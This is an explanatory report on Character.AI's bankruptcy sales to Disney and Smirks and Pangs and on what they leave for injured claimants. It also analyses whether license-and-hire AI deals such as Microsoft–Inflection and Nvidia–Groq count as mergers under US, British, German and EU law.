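Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company counted more than 200 parties to notify but had not yet filed its schedules of assets and liabilities. The first filings therefore do not show how much of the debt came from lawsuits.

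Disney was the first bidder, offering $20 million for a perpetual non-exclusive license. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, cites a *Wired* report that Disney had asked the startup to file for bankruptcy so Disney could get the technology without the lawsuits. A French article, *Disney a trouvé le moyen d'acquérir Character.ai sans hériter des poursuites judiciaires*, says that Disney would also hire much of the staff and compares the plan to a reverse acquihire. This would be Character.AI's second license-and-hire deal in a little over two years.

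The dates fit *Wired*'s account. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the court-approved notice, mentions a services agreement between Disney and the startup dated September 18, more than three weeks before the petition. The two companies had clearly planned some of this together, but that does not prove who first suggested bankruptcy.

A bankruptcy sale would give Disney a court order that can protect it from the seller's liabilities, which Google did not get in its 2024 deal with Character.AI. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a court to approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court, held in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003) that such a sale can bar claims that the buyer is liable as the seller's successor. Google has to rely on the ordinary rules if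 someone argues that it inherited Character.AI's liabilities.

The buyer of the app wants the same protection. On November 16 Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a newly formed company, signed a contract to buy the app, the models, the brand and the user accounts for $10 million. The contract calls for a court finding that the buyer is not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, and for permission to transfer the chats without further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks expire at closing.

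State attorneys general had asked for the reverse, with conditions that would bind any buyer, including better age checks, a privacy program and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions. The judge had already indicated on October 30 that he would overrule objections to the sale procedures. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale in November. The following week the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on condition that the company say who was behind it. The company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

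Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its license for $20 million. Character.ai has promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18, although the states believe it has recorded many minors as adults. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, 2026.

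### What the bankruptcy leaves for claimants

The two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the company's reported debts. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. If that continued, it would lose more than $20 million between the petition and the planned closing on December 31. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, then the lawyers and bankers working on the case. People with injury claims are ordinary unsecured creditors and share whatever remains with suppliers and others. They rank ahead of shareholders, but the shareholders from 2024 have already been paid.

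A bankruptcy petition automatically pauses private lawsuits against the debtor, and people with claims file them in the bankruptcy instead. Government enforcement can usually continue, so Kentucky could keep seeking an order against the company, but it would have to join the other creditors to collect any money. Pennsylvania's medical board, which acted in May 2026 over a character that allegedly posed as a doctor, would be in a similar position.

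The families who settled in January are safest if they have already been paid. If Character.AI still owed them money when it filed for bankruptcy in October, they are unsecured creditors for the unpaid amount. The company may also be able to recover payments it made in the 90 days before the petition if they favored some creditors over others. The bankruptcy does not reduce anything Google agreed to pay. The settlement terms are private, so nobody outside the case can tell which of these situations applies.

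### Could anyone recover the 2024 payout?

Nobody has reported a claim by the bankrupt company against its founders, its former investors or Google. If Character.AI paid its shareholders in August 2024, the federal voidable-transfer rule would not cover those payments, because it reaches back only two years before the petition, to October 12, 2024. The deal with Google came ten weeks before that date. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) dates the founders' departure to September, which would still be too early. But if some shareholders received an installment after October 12, the federal rule would cover it.

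State law is more useful. Delaware and California both generally allow four years to sue. If that time had not run out when the bankruptcy petition was filed, the Bankruptcy Code lets the debtor's estate (the property and legal claims that the court oversees for creditors) use state law, and the estate then has at least two years to sue.

| Claim | Ordinary time limit | For a payout in August 2024 |
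|---|---|---|
| Federal voidable transfer | Transfers in the two years before the petition | Too late |
| State voidable transfer | Four years, sometimes longer for deliberate fraud | The estate has until about October 2028 |
| Directors' breach of duty in Delaware | Three years | The estate has until about October 2028 |
| Unlawful dividend or share buyback in Delaware | Six years | August 2030 |

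Former shareholders would have a strong defense even to a timely claim. The Bankruptcy Code protects many payments for shares that pass through financial institutions, unless the estate proves actual intent under the federal rule, and the deadline for that claim has passed. The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Merit Management v. FTI Consulting* (2018), holding that it does not apply just because a bank acted as a go-between. Investors who sold their shares back might still qualify, depending on how the payment worked. Ordinary dividends are less likely to qualify.

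The company's current managers initially control the estate's claims, and they may not want to sue the people who used to run the company. Creditors can ask the court for permission to sue in their place. Disney's $20 million purchase includes "certain Company claims", which the company's announcement doesn't identify. These may only be claims about the licensed technology or against Disney. If they included the right to recover the 2024 payout, creditors would lose that right in return for a share of Disney's money. The proposed order for Disney's purchase also contains releases, so creditors have good reason to read both documents closely before the hearing.

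A successful claim could be worth much more than the app, since Shazeer's reported share of the payout alone is several times the price of everything sold at the auction. He has since moved from Google to OpenAI, according to Dupré, but that would not affect a claim for money he received as a shareholder.

### Did the Google deal cause the bankruptcy?

The company blamed its costs. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites 404 Media's report on a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on employees.

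Lawsuits made this worse but don't seem to have been decisive. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but also described the business as unsustainable without them. That account is not neutral, since a company facing suits over children's deaths might prefer to blame computing costs. Still, the gap between computing costs and revenue is large enough to bankrupt a company that gets no new investment.

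The license-and-hire deal had mixed effects on those losses. After the founders and their colleagues left for Google, many other employees quit because they doubted the company would survive. The company also switched from its own models to adapted open ones, which Adams described as a way to cut costs. By his account, it had always struggled to make a profit, so it would probably have needed rescuing without the deal. Dupré calls the $2.7 billion a "lifeline", which is fair for the shareholders but overstates what the business got.

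The payout matters more than the departures, because a tenth of Google's money, $270 million, would have covered losses of $8.5 million a month for more than two and a half years. The Texas families alleged that Character.AI had 18 months of financing, which would have run out around February 2026. The company lasted eight months longer, but the families' claim that this was a wind-down period looks more plausible now than it did in January.

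Keeping the extra $270 million might only have delayed the bankruptcy, because investors don't normally leave money in a business that loses it every month. They could reasonably have asked the board to shut the app down and return what was left. But if Character.AI had formally dissolved in 2024, its directors would have had to set money aside for likely claims before paying investors. Sewell Setzer had died five months before the deal, and the company would have had to consider what it knew about other children using the app.

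## When US law treats a deal as an acquisition

If Google had bought Character.AI in August 2024, the two companies would have had to report the deal to the US government and wait before closing it. Google instead took a license and hired the founders, and hiring companies have generally treated such deals as needing no report. They are right only if the startup hands over nothing that counts as an "asset" under US merger law. Officials have questioned that position since 2024, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

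### Section 7 and the HSR Act

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if the effect may be to reduce competition substantially or to create a monopoly. The original version covered only shares, and Congress added assets in 1950. The ban applies at any price, and the government can sue long after a deal. For example, the chemical company DuPont bought a large stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled against DuPont in 1957.

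Companies are hard to separate once they have combined, so the HSR Act requires them to report large deals in advance. The minimum for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Deals above roughly $535 million must be reported regardless of the companies' size, and those in between only if the companies are large enough. The FTC values assets at the price paid or their fair market value, whichever is greater. After reporting, companies must wait thirty days to close the deal, and officials who want a closer look can extend the wait by sending a "second request" for documents.

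Courts can fine a company for failing to report a deal when required, even if the deal did not harm competition. The maximum fine was about $53,000 a day in 2025. A deal too small to report can still break Section 7, and the government can challenge a deal it earlier let through.

### Canon, Toshiba and the anti-avoidance rule

Under an FTC rule, 16 C.F.R. 801.90, officials must disregard any arrangement "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to report a deal, and must apply the HSR Act to the deal's substance.

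The FTC applied this rule to Canon's 2016 purchase of Toshiba's medical-equipment business. Toshiba wanted the money before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. As Fridman describes the scheme, Toshiba sold all the voting shares in the business for $900 to a company created for the purpose. Canon paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share, a type of purchase that does not normally require a report. The new company held the business until Canon could take full control. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019 to settle the case.

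The penalty was less than 0.1% of the price. A company that wrongly failed to report a $17 billion deal for a year would face a maximum fine of about $19 million, a similar proportion. Fines on this scale are unlikely to change how Google or Nvidia designs a deal.

The case against Canon was easier than one against Microsoft would be, because Canon always meant to own the business and soon did. Microsoft does not own Inflection and has shown no sign of wanting to. Officials could probably find evidence that the parties to some license-and-hire deals wanted to avoid review, since insiders told the *New York Times* so. They would still have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition of shares or assets. Past cases offer little help because companies usually settle them.

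### The argument that know-how is an asset

Fridman argues that officials can already require reports of license-and-hire deals. Her argument has five steps:

1. The HSR Act covers acquisitions of assets, and the word "assets" is broad.
2. A company's know-how and business information are assets.
3. In a license-and-hire deal, they move to the hiring company with the employees.
4. The hiring company pays the startup for them, whatever the contract calls the payment.
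5. A large enough license-and-hire deal is therefore an acquisition of assets, and the parties must report it.

She relies on a 1960 case to support a broad reading of "assets". Columbia Pictures had obtained an exclusive license to distribute Universal's old films to television. A federal judge in New York treated the license as an acquisition of assets under Section 7, although he ruled for the companies on the question of competition. He wrote that "the final answer is not in the dictionary" and that a company's bookkeeping was relevant but not conclusive. By that reasoning, the "purchase consideration" in Nvidia's accounts would be evidence that the Groq deal was an acquisition, but would not settle the question.

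Fridman's main evidence that know-how is an asset comes from merger settlements. Officials often let a merger proceed if the companies sell part of the combined business to a competitor, and the court or FTC order lists what they must sell. Several orders list know-how and technical information. A 2019 order concerning the food distributor US Foods defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". She reasons that if one company can sell these things, another can buy them.

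This is suggestive, but companies agree to such orders to get a merger through, and may accept definitions that a judge would not read into the HSR Act. The know-how in these orders also usually comes with factories, brands or contracts. A 1990 FTC staff opinion, which Fridman mentions only in a footnote, is more useful because it concerns the HSR Act itself. Staff agreed that the Act still covered a deal after the parties had restructured it to include only intangible assets, including customer lists, trade secrets, know-how and goodwill. But a buyer of trade secrets owns them afterward, whereas Microsoft received a license.

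She uses prices as evidence that the hiring company is paying for more than a license. If Microsoft had wanted only the people, it could have offered them more money and paid Inflection nothing. She cites data showing that AI licensing deals since 2020 have cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year. As of 2018, the largest upfront payment for a drug license was $240 million.

The comparison is rough. The AI figures are for licenses to data, as Fridman acknowledges, and she overlooks Amazon's $380 million payment for Covariant when she calls the drug payment about a third of the smallest license-and-hire payment. The $25 million that Amazon reportedly paid for Adept's license would be an ordinary price in her data, but nothing there comes close to the $2.4 billion that Google paid for Windsurf's license or to what Nvidia paid for Groq's.

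Inflection's waiver may support her argument better than the prices do. California, where many of these startups are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so the engineers were largely free to leave. They had no right to take confidential information with them, but the waiver reduced the risk that Inflection would sue over that. Together with the license, the waiver made it much safer for Microsoft to use what its new engineers knew, which looks like a transfer of something that belonged to Inflection.

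### Objections

**A non-exclusive license transfers no control.** This objection is only partly right, because Section 7 and the HSR Act also cover purchases of assets that leave the seller independent. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed hands, and that a license like Groq's does not transfer control. The objection is stronger if it means that the startup has given nothing up. *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2026), written for the technology trade association NetChoice, argues that the owner of the technology remains in the market after granting a non-exclusive license.

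The 2017 licensing guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department apply merger analysis to exclusive licenses, including those that are non-exclusive in name but exclusive in fact. Officials could argue that Inflection's license became exclusive in fact once the startup shifted its focus away from consumers. Fridman advises against relying on this argument, because lawyers would respond by moving money from the license fee to something else, such as the promise not to sue.

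Fridman cites a 2015 case in which the D.C. Circuit upheld an FTC rule on drug patents. Under the rule, a company that takes over the rights to a drug must report the deal even if the patent owner keeps a limited right to manufacture the drug for that company. She concludes that a transfer of rights need not be exclusive. But a patent owner that can only manufacture for its licensee has given up almost everything of commercial value, while Groq can still sell its chips to anyone.

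**Employees are free to move.** In *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, notes that the HSR Act covers "voting securities or assets" and argues that acquihires transfer only labor. Fridman accepts that hiring people is not an acquisition, however many of them move, and thinks review might be wrong if the startup received no payment. ITIF's description fits that case but leaves out the license and the billions of dollars that went with it.

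Her reply creates a problem, because if paying the startup makes a deal reportable, some companies will hire the team and pay the startup nothing. Investors would then lose their payout, and people harmed by the startup's product would have no fee to collect from. The investors' bargaining power and the startup's own legal claims would often discourage this.

**These deals are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.** Lawyers at Davis Polk (2026) warn that a badly designed rule on acquihires and non-exclusive licenses could require companies to report a great many ordinary deals. Companies license software and hire from one another every day, and sometimes both happen between the same two companies. Fridman agrees that the rule must be narrow and suggests three factors for officials to consider.

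One factor is the total payment, whatever the contract calls it, perhaps with a higher threshold than for other deals or a special rule for AI. Another is how much of the staff moved and whether the people left behind can still compete. She would not set a minimum percentage of staff, since a few founders may be worth billions to the hiring company. The last factor is whether the hiring company takes over the startup's old business while the startup changes direction. The table applies these factors to four deals.

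| Deal | Reported payment | Staff | Who carries on the startup's old business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 | Mostly Microsoft, which put the team to work on consumer AI |
| Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 of 130 | The startup kept the app but stopped developing its own models |
| Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion or $20 billion | Chief executive, president and top engineers | Both, since Groq still operates and Nvidia is developing its technology |
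| Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | Offers to 109; the founders stay | Mostly Poolside, although about 100 of its engineers are to work on Nvidia's models |

Only the Inflection deal clearly meets all three tests. Whether the others count as acquisitions depends on how much weight officials give to the price, and Fridman does not say how to balance the factors. That omission would be acceptable in a lawsuit years later, but a company deciding whether to report a deal needs to know the answer before it closes.

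A simpler rule would require a report whenever a company pays a startup more than the threshold and hires its founders or senior engineers at about the same time. It would catch some harmless deals, but reporting a deal doesn't prohibit it. Hedger cites an FTC estimate that the older version of the reporting form takes about 37 hours to prepare, which is little work for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The delay would matter more, especially to a startup like Poolside that was running out of time to pay for computers.

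### What officials have done

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, worried in 2021 that technology companies might be structuring deals to avoid reporting them, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). The FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection in 2024, less than three months after their deal. Three senators then wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about Amazon and Adept, and within days the press reported an informal FTC inquiry into that deal. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was investigating Google and Character.AI. Fridman found no published results from the Inflection inquiry as of May 2026.

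In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of large cloud companies' investments in AI developers, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, none of which was a license-and-hire deal. The staff were concerned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). They took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, agreed with some of the report and dissented from the rest in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025).

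The day after that report, the *Washington Post* described a whistleblower's complaint about Amazon's deal with Covariant. Complaints like this matter more for license-and-hire deals than for mergers because, when companies don't report a deal, officials have to learn the terms from insiders or the press, or demand them from the companies.

In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador publicly warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine a talent deal even if nobody had reported it. The next day, Ferguson said the agency was beginning to check whether such deals were attempts to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He did not offer a general test, but Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* quotes him as considering whether the FTC needed to issue "additional guidance".

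In a February 4 letter to both agencies (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators including Elizabeth Warren said that the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals "function as de facto mergers", cited the anti-avoidance rule, and urged officials to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. They treated Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI as part of the same problem, which confuses matters a little, because Meta bought shares and Section 7 covers that without a new theory of assets.

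On March 25 the two agencies asked the public whether the reporting rules adequately cover acquihires and licenses. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes a growing number of unreported deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies raised a similar concern about convertible securities, such as the note Google held from Character.AI.

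Any new rule would probably face a lawsuit. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's expanded reporting form because the agency had not shown that its benefits justified its costs. The D.C. Circuit's 2015 ruling on drug patents also offers less support than it did, because the judges deferred to the FTC's reading of the HSR Act, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Unlike many agencies, however, the FTC has express authority to define the terms of its statute, with the Justice Department's agreement. A rule that defined "assets" to include know-how would therefore be easier to defend in court than a policy statement that did the same. Hedger argues that the agencies would exceed their authority if they widened the reporting duty through informal "clarifications".

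Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC had got better at learning about these deals early and was studying whether its existing tools were sufficient. He also said that companies no longer needed to structure deals this way to get a fair hearing: "I might block your deal if it's illegal." He said he felt nervous whenever he saw a billion-dollar acquihire.

The most serious known inquiry concerns Nvidia and Groq. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the Justice Department opened it soon after the deal was announced in December 2025 and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, and the senators put it at $20 billion. Nvidia called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". Stanciuc notes that Nvidia was defending the outcome and did not address whether the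 parties chose the structure to avoid review. She reports that officials could seek fines but would be unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

The Groq deal may be the best test of Section 7, even though the Inflection deal looks more like an acquisition. Nvidia already dominates training chips, and McKinsey expects inference, Groq's specialty, to make up more than half of AI computing work by 2030. Losing Groq as a strong independent rival could plausibly weaken competition in inference. Officials would still need evidence that Groq was likely to become a serious rival. The FTC made a related argument against Meta's purchase of Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software, and lost in 2023.

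### The case for the deals

Hedger presents acquihires as a useful way out for failing startups. Early employees and investors get something back, engineers move to a company that can use them, and their work survives. He cites a survey in which 58% of US startup founders hoped to sell their company and only 17% hoped to list it on a stock exchange. If selling becomes slower and less certain, investors may put less money into startups.

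This describes Poolside's position better than Inflection's. Inflection was popular and well funded, though its investors may have foreseen trouble that outsiders could not. In addition, the survey is about sales of whole companies, which normally pay all the shareholders.

ITIF argues that licenses spread technology, that employers around the world compete for engineers, and that officials can still sue over the rare harmful deal after it closes. It also denies that these deals are generally hard to undo. That denial seems doubtful, because a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory. A court could order Nvidia to license its improvements to others, or stop a hiring company from enforcing agreements that keep staff from leaving, but neither order would rebuild the startup's team.

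Hiring can also increase competition. A company that bids for engineers raises their pay, and a startup's team may build better products with a large company's computers and customers. Ferguson himself told MLex that the market for large language models was "so competitive right now", and that companies more often buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival. If he is right, officials might have approved many license-and-hire deals if they had reviewed them. Fridman says much the same, and argues only that officials should be able to review the deals first.

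Economic research gives her concern some support. Fridman cites work by Heski Bar-Isaac, Justin Johnson and Volker Nocke, who found that a company can use acquihires to gain bargaining power over specialized workers by reducing the number of employers competing for them. The effect could be strong in AI, where such workers are scarce. But the high pay of top AI engineers suggests that companies still compete intensely for them, so the harm may fall mainly on less famous engineers and on new startups trying to hire them.

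A 2026 study by Nikolaus Seitz and Erik Lehmann found that employees who arrive as a team are considerably less likely to leave. A hiring company might therefore pay extra for a whole group simply because it wants the group to stay. This doesn't settle whether the group's know-how is an asset, but it means that a high price doesn't prove a plan to remove a competitor.

### Why merger review does not decide who pays

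If Google had reported its deal with Character.AI and officials had spent a year reviewing it, they would have asked whether the deal left users with fewer or worse chatbots and whether it gave Google too much power over AI engineers. They would not have had to find out how many children the app had harmed or how much money the startup would keep for claims. A condition requiring the company to hold back $270 million for injured users would have had nothing to do with competition, and Section 7 gives officials no clear basis for demanding one.

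Approval of the deal in a merger review would not have protected Google from Megan Garcia's claims, because such a review does not decide who built a product or helped to release it. If officials had found that the companies should have reported the deal, any fine would have gone to the US Treasury. Garcia could not have sued for damages under the Clayton Act, because private plaintiffs can recover them only for injury to their "business or property".

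A ruling that license-and-hire deals are acquisitions of assets would give injured people only limited help, because a company that buys assets does not ordinarily inherit the seller's liabilities. A Pi user suing Microsoft would still need an exception, such as de facto merger. Evidence from the antitrust review might help, for example a document in which Microsoft described itself as taking over Inflection's whole business. Officials must keep HSR filings confidential, but a judge in the user's case could order Microsoft to hand over its own copy.

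Stricter reporting rules could still indirectly change who pays. If a license-and-hire deal required the same waiting period as a purchase, some hiring companies would presumably buy the startup instead. Its liabilities would then stay with a business that the buyer owned and wanted to protect. Other companies would presumably hire the engineers without paying the startup anything, which would leave injured users with even less to collect.

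## When European law treats a deal as a merger

British, German and EU officials all concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. American lawyers still disagree about whether it was. Inflection was too small for the German authority or the European Commission to review the deal, because it gave its chatbot, Pi, away free and had few users in Germany. The British authority reviewed the deal and cleared it.

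### Britain: a hired team as an enterprise

The fullest public account of the deal is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain. Besides the job offers, the license and the promise not to sue, it describes two agreements that the press hardly noticed. Microsoft enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and promised that some of its new staff would give Inflection engineering help for a transition period.

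Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi, its users or its brand. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent" but also pointed to other motives, which the CMA removed from the published version. Microsoft's explanation did not concern liability, but the deal left Inflection with the part of the business most likely to attract claims.

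Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal if it is large enough and two or more enterprises "cease to be distinct", meaning that they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it need not be a company. Inflection could therefore remain independent while some of its activities passed to Microsoft.

It is hard to tell an enterprise from what British judges call "bare assets", such as equipment that a company could have bought anywhere. The UK Supreme Court considered the difference in 2015. Eurotunnel had bought most of the ferries of SeaFrance, a French company in liquidation, and many of the old crew had gone back to work on them. The judges accepted the finding that Eurotunnel had acquired an enterprise. Under their approach, officials ask whether the buyer got more than it could have by buying equipment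 and hiring workers separately, and whether the extra benefit came from the assets having been used together before.

Inflection's staff fit this description well. They arrived at Microsoft with shared projects and ways of working, and they continued developing consumer AI there. Microsoft would not have gained this by hiring the same number of engineers from many different companies. The license helped show that there was an enterprise, but the CMA considered the team's know-how enough without it, because AI technology quickly goes out of date unless skilled people keep developing it.

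Microsoft objected that each employee had resigned and accepted a job individually, and that no offer depended on how many others accepted. It said the new staff worked on Copilot, not Pi. It also argued that Inflection still owned everything it had made and could license it to anyone, so Microsoft did not control what became of it. In the law firm Noerr's summary, Microsoft's position was that it had acquired mere "factors of production".

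The CMA replied that the core of the team had moved, whatever form the contracts took. It also noted that Inflection and its shareholders had to sign the promise not to sue before Microsoft made its offers, which makes the hiring look much less like ordinary recruitment. As for Inflection's control of its own technology, the CMA accepted that Inflection was now an independent company, but said the enterprise Microsoft had acquired was the team's work on AI models and chatbots.

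That reasoning is convincing about the staff but less so about the size of the deal. Inflection's revenue was too small for the CMA's turnover test, so the CMA had to show that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and that the deal had increased their share. Using visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, it calculated a combined share of 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than five percentage points. Much of the total presumably came from ChatGPT, because the CMA treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's due to Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

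Microsoft objected that its share had not grown, because no Pi users had moved to Copilot. The CMA answered that visits to Pi just before the deal were the best measure of the strength of what Microsoft had acquired. This is the weakest step in the decision, because engineers who change employers do not bring their old product's visitors with them.

The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi was not much of a competitor. It had a very small share of UK visits and, unlike many rivals, had not increased or kept its users. Competing companies did not see its selling point, emotional intelligence, as a threat, and they could easily have copied its features. Inflection had also begun offering its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers the CMA heard from could name anything that made these models more attractive than those of established suppliers.

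The decision is a limited precedent. At this first stage, the CMA only had to believe that the deal "is or may be" a merger. Microsoft had little reason to appeal because the CMA cleared the deal. No court has considered whether a hired team can be an enterprise in these circumstances.

A Pi user with a claim could not use the CMA's decision to make Microsoft pay Inflection's debts, but it might be useful evidence. A lawyer arguing for a de facto merger in Massachusetts could cite the finding that Microsoft carried on part of Inflection's business. The loan and the engineering help are relevant to a different claim, that Microsoft knowingly assisted Inflection with a defective product. If the help kept Pi running, that would be a strong fact for the claimant, but the CMA removed the details of what the engineers did.

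Under TUPE, the British regulations that protect employees when a business changes hands, the new employer takes on the old one's liabilities to the staff who transfer. Microsoft argued that its hiring was not such a transfer. Even if it had been, TUPE would not have made Microsoft responsible for what the old employer owed its customers.

### Germany: a takeover with too few users

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, announced in November 2024 that the hiring and the terms on Inflection's intellectual property together amounted to a "de facto takeover" (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). German merger law covers the purchase of a substantial part of another company's assets as well as of its shares, but the authority did not say in its short announcement which category it meant. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that such deals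 were "ultimately about transferring the competitive potential of a target company".

Germany can review purchases of startups with little revenue if the buyer pays more than €400 million and the startup has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft had paid more than that, but the Bundeskartellamt thought Pi had too few German users and closed the case. According to a note on LexBlog, it had also decided in 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

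Some German legal scholars took the Inflection announcement to mean that hiring a competitor's key employees can count as a merger even if the hiring company acquires nothing else. Wolters Kluwer's *Hire And Higher?* describes their argument that direct hiring can change a market as much as buying the company would. It also describes a contrary case. After the Bundeskartellamt stopped the ticket seller CTS Eventim from buying the concert agency Four Artists, CTS set up a new business and quickly hired most of the agency's staff. Mundt told the German press that this did not trigger merger control.

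The two cases are consistent if the payment and the license made the difference. Microsoft paid Inflection for a license to its technology and for its agreement to the hiring, and the Bundeskartellamt relied on the license, the payment and the hiring together. On that reading, German law is narrower than the CMA's view that acquiring a team may be enough by itself for a merger. A company that hired a whole team and paid the startup nothing might avoid German review.

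### The EU: a lasting change of control

Under the EU Merger Regulation, a merger is called a concentration and requires a lasting change of control over a business or part of one. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence, which can come from shares, contracts or a right to use the business's assets. A minority stake can be enough. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* mentions a stake of 23.93% that gave control because the other shareholders were scattered and rarely came to meetings. Nvidia's stake of about 8% in Poolside would probably not be enough by itself. Meta's 49% of Scale AI might be, depending on the rights that came with it.

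Under the Commission's guidance, a license by itself counts as a merger only if it is exclusive, at least in some territory, and the revenue-earning activity moves with it. Microsoft's non-exclusive license from Inflection would have failed that test, so the Commission had to consider the deal as a whole. The European Commission (2024) concluded that the deal included "all assets necessary to transfer Inflection's position" in the markets for AI models and chatbots. It also relied on Inflection's announcement that it would shift its focus to its AI studio for business customers.

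Startups can easily avoid creating evidence like that announcement. A startup that promises to keep its old product going looks less like a company that has left the market, whatever has happened to its staff. Character.AI kept its app. This gives companies a reason to leave a working product behind. That is better for users than an immediate closure, but Character.AI went bankrupt two years later.

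The table applies the three definitions to a startup that is paid for a non-exclusive license and loses different numbers of staff. It does not consider whether the deal is large enough to review. Only the first column is based on an actual decision, and the rest is a prediction from the reasoning in the Inflection case.

| Definition | All the staff move | A quarter of the staff move | Only the founders move |
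|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: part of a business's activities comes under the hiring company's control | Yes | Yes, if they are a team that can carry on one of the startup's activities | Unlikely, unless the founders did most of the work themselves |
| Germany: the hiring and the rights together amount to a takeover | Yes | Unclear, and probably not if the startup can carry on without them | Unlikely |
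| EU: lasting control of a business, or of a part with its own place in the market | Yes, especially if the startup turns to something else | Only if the startup's place in that market moves with them | Very unlikely |

The middle column matters most because it resembles Google's deal with Character.AI. The startup stopped developing its own models afterwards, so the CMA could have treated model development as an activity that passed to Google. The Commission would have had more trouble doing so, because Character.AI earned its money from an app that it kept, and it is not clear that its models had a market presence of their own.

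### Why the price does not count in Brussels

Companies have to notify the Commission of a concentration only if their revenues are large enough. Under the main test, their combined worldwide revenue must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test has lower thresholds, according to Legalblog.ie's *Mergers & Concentrations*, but it still requires at least two companies to have more than €100 million each in the EU. Few startups earn that much. Character.AI's revenue, for example, was at most $64 million a year worldwide.

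Google could therefore have bought all of Character.AI for $2.7 billion without notifying the Commission, and Microsoft could likewise have bought Inflection. A license-and-hire deal may help a company avoid review in the United States, where the price helps determine which deals are reviewed, but it makes much less difference in the EU. Tzanaki's *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control* describes the EU thresholds as "an almost impermeable barrier" to reviewing deals with small targets before they close.

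### Illumina and Grail

Under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, one or more member states can ask the Commission to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between member states and threatens to harm competition significantly in the territory of those making the request. In 2021 the Commission began to encourage such requests even from countries that could not have reviewed the deal themselves.

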